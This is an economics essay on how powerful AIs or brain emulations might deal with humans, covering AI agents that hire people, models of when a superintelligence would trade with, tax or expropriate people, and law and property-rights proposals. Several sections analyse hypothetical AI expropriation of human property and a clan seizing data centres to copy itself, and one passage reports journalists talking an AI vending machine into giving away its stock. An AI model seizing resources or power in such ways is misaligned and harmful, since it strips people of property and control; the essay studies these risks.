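Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and because they may not remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, and we wouldn't have to understand its most complex thoughts to make a useful deal with it. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful deal to make with ants.

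She accepts that the comparison isn't entirely comforting, because ants can do things that we can't, while AI may eventually do everything better than people. But this could happen long after AI becomes powerful, and people might keep many small jobs until then. Even people with no useful skills can sometimes bargain by offering to get out of the way.

One reply is that the stronger party must be able to trust the weaker one as well as talk to it. Unlike ants, a few of the people an AI hired might want to destroy it. Suppose a good night of computing is worth $100 to the clan. After paying the technician $20, it expects to gain $60 a night from hiring him, if the computers would otherwise not run at all. A 1% chance each night that he smashes $6,000 worth of equipment would cancel that gain. The clan could screen workers, keep them away from anything valuable, or have two strangers check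 each other's work, but all of these cost money and make people less attractive than robots as workers.

The technician also has to trust the clan to pay him after he fixes the pump, when the clan no longer needs him that night. If they expect to deal with each other for years, the clan has a reason to keep its word. A firm that the clan can't control could also hold the money until the work is done. A less scrupulous clan might avoid paying people by getting them to work for prizes in an addictive computer game, which would cost it almost nothing.

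### AI agents that already hire people

No emulation has hired anyone, but AI systems began to do so in 2026. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets AI agents search for people by place, skill and price and pay them for physical jobs. A separate account holds the money until the worker sends proof of the work, often a photograph. Semafor lists early requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. It also reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low.

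Far more people have signed up to RentAHuman than have found work there. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that in March the site had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active listings, and that a co-founder counted about 5,500 finished jobs, which is less than one for every hundred workers. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but it doesn't give the number of completed tasks.

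It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from 20 February. Posters had used a web browser for 204 of them and a connection meant for software for the other 99. The method of posting doesn't show whether a listing came from a person or an AI, because a person can use the software connection and a program can operate a browser. Workers had even less information, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used the software connection. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed that nobody had filled the job.

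*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports similar results from a later count. It covered 779 listings found on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 carried a "human" label, and only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that even a genuine AI agent usually works for the company or developer that connected it to the site. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* gives the site's own examples of jobs, which include recording household chores to train robots and staffing an AI-managed laundromat.

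These employers deal with hidden effort much as the model predicts, by paying only for work they can check. YeckehZaare found that employers asked for photographs in 37% of the listings, proof of identity in 31% and repeated checks in 19%. They asked for photographs more often in listings with an agent or bot label than in those with a human label (57% against 35%), though 20 names are too few to show a general difference. Requiring proof can save an employer money even if it has to cover the worker's cost of providing it. If proof that always exposed careless work cost the technician $2 to provide, the clan would have to pay him $12 instead of $10, still much less than the $20 it pays when it sees only the result.

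Some AI systems also manage staff for months at a time. The start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. It also signed the lease and, according to Moneywise, still approves significant purchases.

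Luna has proved easy to take advantage of. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it excused all 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, even when this meant closing the shop. Luna had written a rule that three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a formal warning but, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, forgot it. When one employee said they would be in at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna detected the lateness but did not penalize it. Likewise, the camera in the technician's case reduces the rent only because he loses his bonus when it catches him.

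In August, Luna became the first AI manager known to have fired someone, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it needed a lot of help. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Mint, Luna at first suggested only a verbal warning, and recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it that formal conversations had already taken place. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

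At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the staff understood the physical side of the business much better than their AI manager did. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how the AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the AI's stranger purchases.

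Outsiders have exploited these systems too. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock. A newer Andon Labs agent resisted similar attempts by journalists at *Fortune*, including a forged letter on hotel notepaper. However, Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders and bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

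Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told TIME that AI systems "will be bottlenecked by physical labour", which is also the situation of the clan of emulations. But the clan would be much more capable than Luna, and it might have no human company behind it. Luna's staff could take Andon Labs to court if Luna forgot to pay them, whereas a technician employed by the clan might have nobody to sue.

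## When a stronger party would trade with humans, tax them or take what they have

So far the clan has had to win its technician's cooperation. Even if it could take what people own, it might choose not to. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works out when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hold back even if it cared nothing for human welfare. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc, and humans own the zinc. He starts with humans who can defend themselves and removes their defences one at a time.

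### Reasons not to take everything

At first a government can still punish the AI by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, unless it expects to be punished. People will punish it only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. They would punish a $1,000 theft if doing so cost $300 but not if it cost $5,000, and the AI can work this out in advance. Thompson concludes that people may sensibly tolerate some theft. But his model contains only one theft, which makes punishment look less worthwhile than it is. Real governments often spend far more on catching a thief than the thief stole, because they want to deter others.

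Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If it takes everything, people will move some of their mining to a rival that takes less. So it may take only part of their zinc each period and leave them enough reason to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects only people who can leave. The technician could move to another town, but a mine can't, and the rivals might agree not to compete. (If a family needs a month to move, an AI running at a thousand times human speed has 83 subjective years to notice and stop them.)

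In the third case, the AI has no rivals and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has a stake in what his subjects will produce later. Let $S$ be what the AI gains by taking everything now, $T$ what it gains each period by taxing, and $s$ what it can take in each later period once people have little reason to work. Its patience, $\delta$, is the value it puts on a gain next period compared with the same gain today. Taxing forever is worth

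$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

and taking everything now is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. Taxing is at least as good if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 30 and $s$ is 5, $\delta$ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. The same condition applies when there are rivals, but $s$ is then what the AI can still take after people have moved.

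Thompson expects a digital mind to pass this test easily, because it doesn't have to die and so has most of its life ahead of it. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would feel safe investing more.

Speed weakens this argument. Suppose the mines take a calendar year to produce each new batch of zinc, and the AI lives through a thousand subjective years in that time. If it values a gain one subjective year away at 99.9% of a gain today, it is far more patient than most people. But over the thousand years its $\delta$ is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, so it takes everything. For $\delta$ to reach 0.74, the AI would have to discount the future by at most about 0.03% per subjective year. It may also expect its own values to drift before the next batch arrives, which gives it less reason to wait.

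Thompson's last case looks the bleakest, because the AI has only one chance to take anything and therefore no reason to protect future output. Here he draws on research into banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce a large surplus, the AI will take it, so they produce only what they need to live on. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance, and it will do so if

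$$\beta E \ge I$$

where $E$ is what the AI gains from the trade, $I$ is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ is its patience over the time it waits for delivery. With $E$ at 20 and $I$ at 15, $\beta$ must be at least 0.75.

Nobody has to organise this strike, because anyone who produces a surplus loses it. Thompson describes people as worse off here than under a ruler who taxes them. But under the payoffs he gives, people whom the AI pays in advance do better than they would under that ruler, because they get the full gains from trade. The strategy can't protect things that already exist, such as land or houses.

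So Thompson expects the worst outcome only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave and face an AI that is short-sighted.

### When human output stops being worth having

Apart from punishment, each of these protections depends on the AI wanting what people will produce later. Thompson accepts that an AI might need nothing from humans. He thinks it would then have little reason to steal from them, although it might harm them in other ways. But his model leaves out the case of an AI that needs people today and expects to stop needing them.

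Suppose there is a 30% chance each period that machines become able to replace people completely, after which human output is worth nothing to the AI. The AI benefits from leaving people productive only if it still needs them next period, so a patience of 0.95 has the same effect as 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. This is below the threshold of 0.74, so the AI takes everything now, although it is as patient as before. With these numbers, the AI gains more by taking everything whenever the chance of replacement is above about 22% per period.

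| Situation, with patience of 0.95 | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything now |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will always need people | 600 | 195 |
| 30% chance of replacement each period, with nothing worth taking afterwards | 90 | 110 |
| The same chance, but the AI can take everything when it stops needing people | 175 | 114 |

The last row is probably more realistic, because people's land would still be useful after their work was not. In that case, the AI does best by taxing people while it needs their work and taking everything afterwards, so being useful protects them only for a while.

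Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better than people has limited computing power, so it may leave some tasks to them and use that power for harder work. For example, suppose a person can mine one kilogram of zinc an hour and an AI can mine ten, but the AI could instead earn $1,000 an hour designing spacecraft. Each kilogram the AI mines then costs it $100 in lost design income, so it would gain by paying the person anything less than $100 an hour to mine.

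That wage depends on machines being scarce. If the AI can build and run another machine for $1 an hour, a kilogram costs it 10 cents to produce, and it will pay a person at most 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but nobody can live on that wage. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) similarly finds, in a model of a whole economy, that wages fall if AI is a close substitute for human labour, and that the value of an extra hour of human work may approach zero as AI capital accumulates. If production requires both AI and people, the gains can be widely shared.

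Hanson mentions a precedent in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers. When cars replaced horses, the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the same point about institutions. States educate people, give them rights and listen to them partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A police force that has to recruit from the public can't treat the public too badly, and its officers can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. An AI economy could give every state similar income, and police who never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that even governments that seized property and committed atrocities relied on people, which limited how long those governments could keep failing their citizens.

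Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians for almost everything else. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive for decades when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the government doesn't need them at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while AI still needed technicians, people would keep their bargaining power.

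### Whether a shared law would protect people anyway

Hanson thinks people could be safe even when nobody needs their work. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired nurse would want low prices and protection from thieves, and wouldn't care much how her neighbours answered a survey about their values. He argues that if robots use the same law with humans as among themselves, people could live comfortably off their property in a world they barely understand. The idea is attractive if values drift, because people would not have to rely on the robots' goodwill.

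*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that values could matter much more than this. Trading with the world economy is useful, but it would be far better if the economy's main aim were to please you. That is true, but it shows only that shared values would be worth having if people could get and keep them.

A more serious objection is that the strong can rewrite the law, so they may not need to break it. Suppose the AIs vote to tax all landowners, human and AI alike, at 90% of the rent their land would earn in its most profitable use. A woman's garden feeds her, but a data centre operator would pay $100,000 a year to rent the plot, so she owes $90,000. She has to sell, and she gets very little because any buyer would owe the same tax.

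*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why powerful agents might keep a law that protects the weak. If no agent is stronger than all the rest combined, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first. Each person he approaches might report him, and the others would then punish him. A majority that succeeds also sets a precedent, so its members might later be robbed as part of another minority. Neither reason requires kindness, but it is hard to tell how well they would work alone, because people also feel sympathy. For instance, people don't band together to rob the elderly, but that may be partly because most people like their grandparents.

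The number of independent agents also matters, because three agents who hold half the world's power can conspire more easily than millions who hold the same share. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of perhaps a thousand people, so a population of billions might contain only a few dozen powerful clans of copies, few enough to coordinate directly.

Assadi develops the argument about precedent in *The case for AI property rights*. He proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that under present law humans and AIs each do best by disabling the other first. They argue that giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides build up many small, profitable trades instead. Their proposal assumes that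 AIs still want human labour, whereas Assadi's is meant to work when people live only off their assets.

In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then stop trusting their own property rights. As evidence of the damage, he cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government seized factories and grain. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the seizures can't explain all of the decline.

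His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that property rights are valuable because those who do useful work need them, and that this gives no reason to extend them to humans who produce nothing. If AIs took property only from those who do no useful work, working AIs would not need to worry. Assadi answers that newer AIs will eventually make today's AIs obsolete too, so an AI that expects to live off its savings one day has a reason to oppose a rule that takes everything from those who do no useful work.

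As a rough calculation, suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and the AIs take it, dividing it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI becomes about 1% richer, but it loses on balance if the precedent adds more than about one percentage point to its chance of losing everything later. If humans owned only 0.01%, an extra risk of more than about one in 10,000 would outweigh the gain. People might therefore be safer with a tiny share of a very rich economy, unless their share included something scarce, such as most of the Earth's surface.

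The extra risk depends on whether AIs think the robbery would stop with humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between robbers and victims makes robbery safer, because everyone can treat it as a special case. American history supports this worry. Assadi argues that driving the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s made other tribes distrust treaties and worsened later wars. But settlers' own property stayed secure, since everyone could see who was on which side of the line. He thinks total seizure is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one with no shared law, as when the British colonised Tasmania. Where contact was more gradual or the gap smaller, conquerors often took less. In India, for example, the British did not confiscate all property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

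Some emulations could share interests with humans. An emulated nurse might have a human sister, own a share of their parents' house and expect newer minds to replace her. She would then have reasons to defend the property of people who had already lost their jobs. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* similarly recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions. Separate courts for emulations would work against this mixing, even if each court were fair.

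Filan also wonders why any company would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would build only AIs that willingly handed over enough to cover their costs, which would give companies a commercial reason to get the AIs' values right. If companies could always get those values right, property rights would hardly matter. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align but later ones to drift, and wants property rights in place before that happens.

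### Who controls the computers

Computing time is the most important thing an emulation can own. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time were easy to steal.

Stolen computing time is particularly dangerous because, unlike a stolen car, it can be used to make more thieves. A clan that breaks into a data centre can fill it with copies of itself, which can then attack the next one. If a clan with 1,000 machines doubled its holdings every week, it would have about a billion after 20 weeks. It would then be stronger than everyone else combined, and neither punishment nor precedent would restrain it.

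Filan makes a similar point about AIs in general. An AI that seized a weaker AI's computers could run extra copies of itself on them, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't turn it into more Americans. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck theirs. Neither claims to know whether valuable computers would stay that fragile.

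Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They think, with less confidence, that it may also be safer if scientists can scan brains before fully understanding them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. They favour developing the technology openly, with free software, if computers can be secure. Openness may be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable, but they tentatively prefer it overall. Since then, AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders, so it is still unclear whether openness is safer.

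### Keeping property through ages of subjective time

If emulated minds run much faster than humans, even very secure laws may not protect humans for long enough. Suppose a nurse retires at 60 and lives off her savings for 30 years, while the minds that run the economy live through 30,000 subjective years, far longer than any human legal system has lasted. If each subjective year brings a one-in-1,000 chance that those minds seize human property, she has only a 37% chance of keeping her savings for one calendar year. For an even chance of keeping them for all 30, the risk must be no more than about one in 43,000 per subjective year.

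AI Impacts suggested studying past expropriations to find out whether people could hold assets for so long. Historical records can be used to estimate how often revolutions and conquests ruin property owners, but they cover only a few thousand years, and all the societies in them needed human workers. The risk may also depend partly on calendar time, for instance if fast minds must wait for slow physical processes such as building a power station. Or the fast minds' institutions might stop changing, as in the lock-in scenarios described earlier.

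Growth can make up for partial losses. If the economy doubled every month, the nurse's $1,000 in a broad fund would become about $4 million in a year. She could lose 99% of that and still be 40 times richer than when she started. Hanson relies on this growth when he says that modest savings and secure property could support many descendants. He accepts that richer minds might outbid them for sea views. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AIs would outbid people for ordinary land and energy too, which would make food expensive. If land prices had also doubled every month, the nurse's $4 million would buy no more land than her $1,000 did at the start.

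She would also have to keep money coming in. In the model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), money that people spend on AI products returns to them only if AIs buy something from people. In the model's lasting outcomes, two parties trade with each other only if each gets at least twice as much value from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own. If AIs buy nothing from people, people do best by buying nothing from AIs, however good the products are. If AIs paid the nurse rent and dividends, she could keep buying their products even if they bought nothing from her, for as long as the payments continued.

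Property law would do little for people with few assets. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that those who enter the period with little savings may be unable to support themselves afterwards, and survey proposals for redistribution. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution makes people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that AIs need their own reasons to keep the present legal system, since both shares and a basic income would be worthless without it.

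Owners have to watch their property as well. The discussion of *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* lists three things that have let ordinary people profit from shares: prices tend to rise, investors have enough information to choose well, and the law stops others from taking their stake. A human investor would struggle to stay informed, because a company could rise, merge and go bankrupt while she slept. She could let a fast emulation of herself manage the money, but after one calendar month it would have lived 83 years without her and might no longer care whether she had enough to live on.
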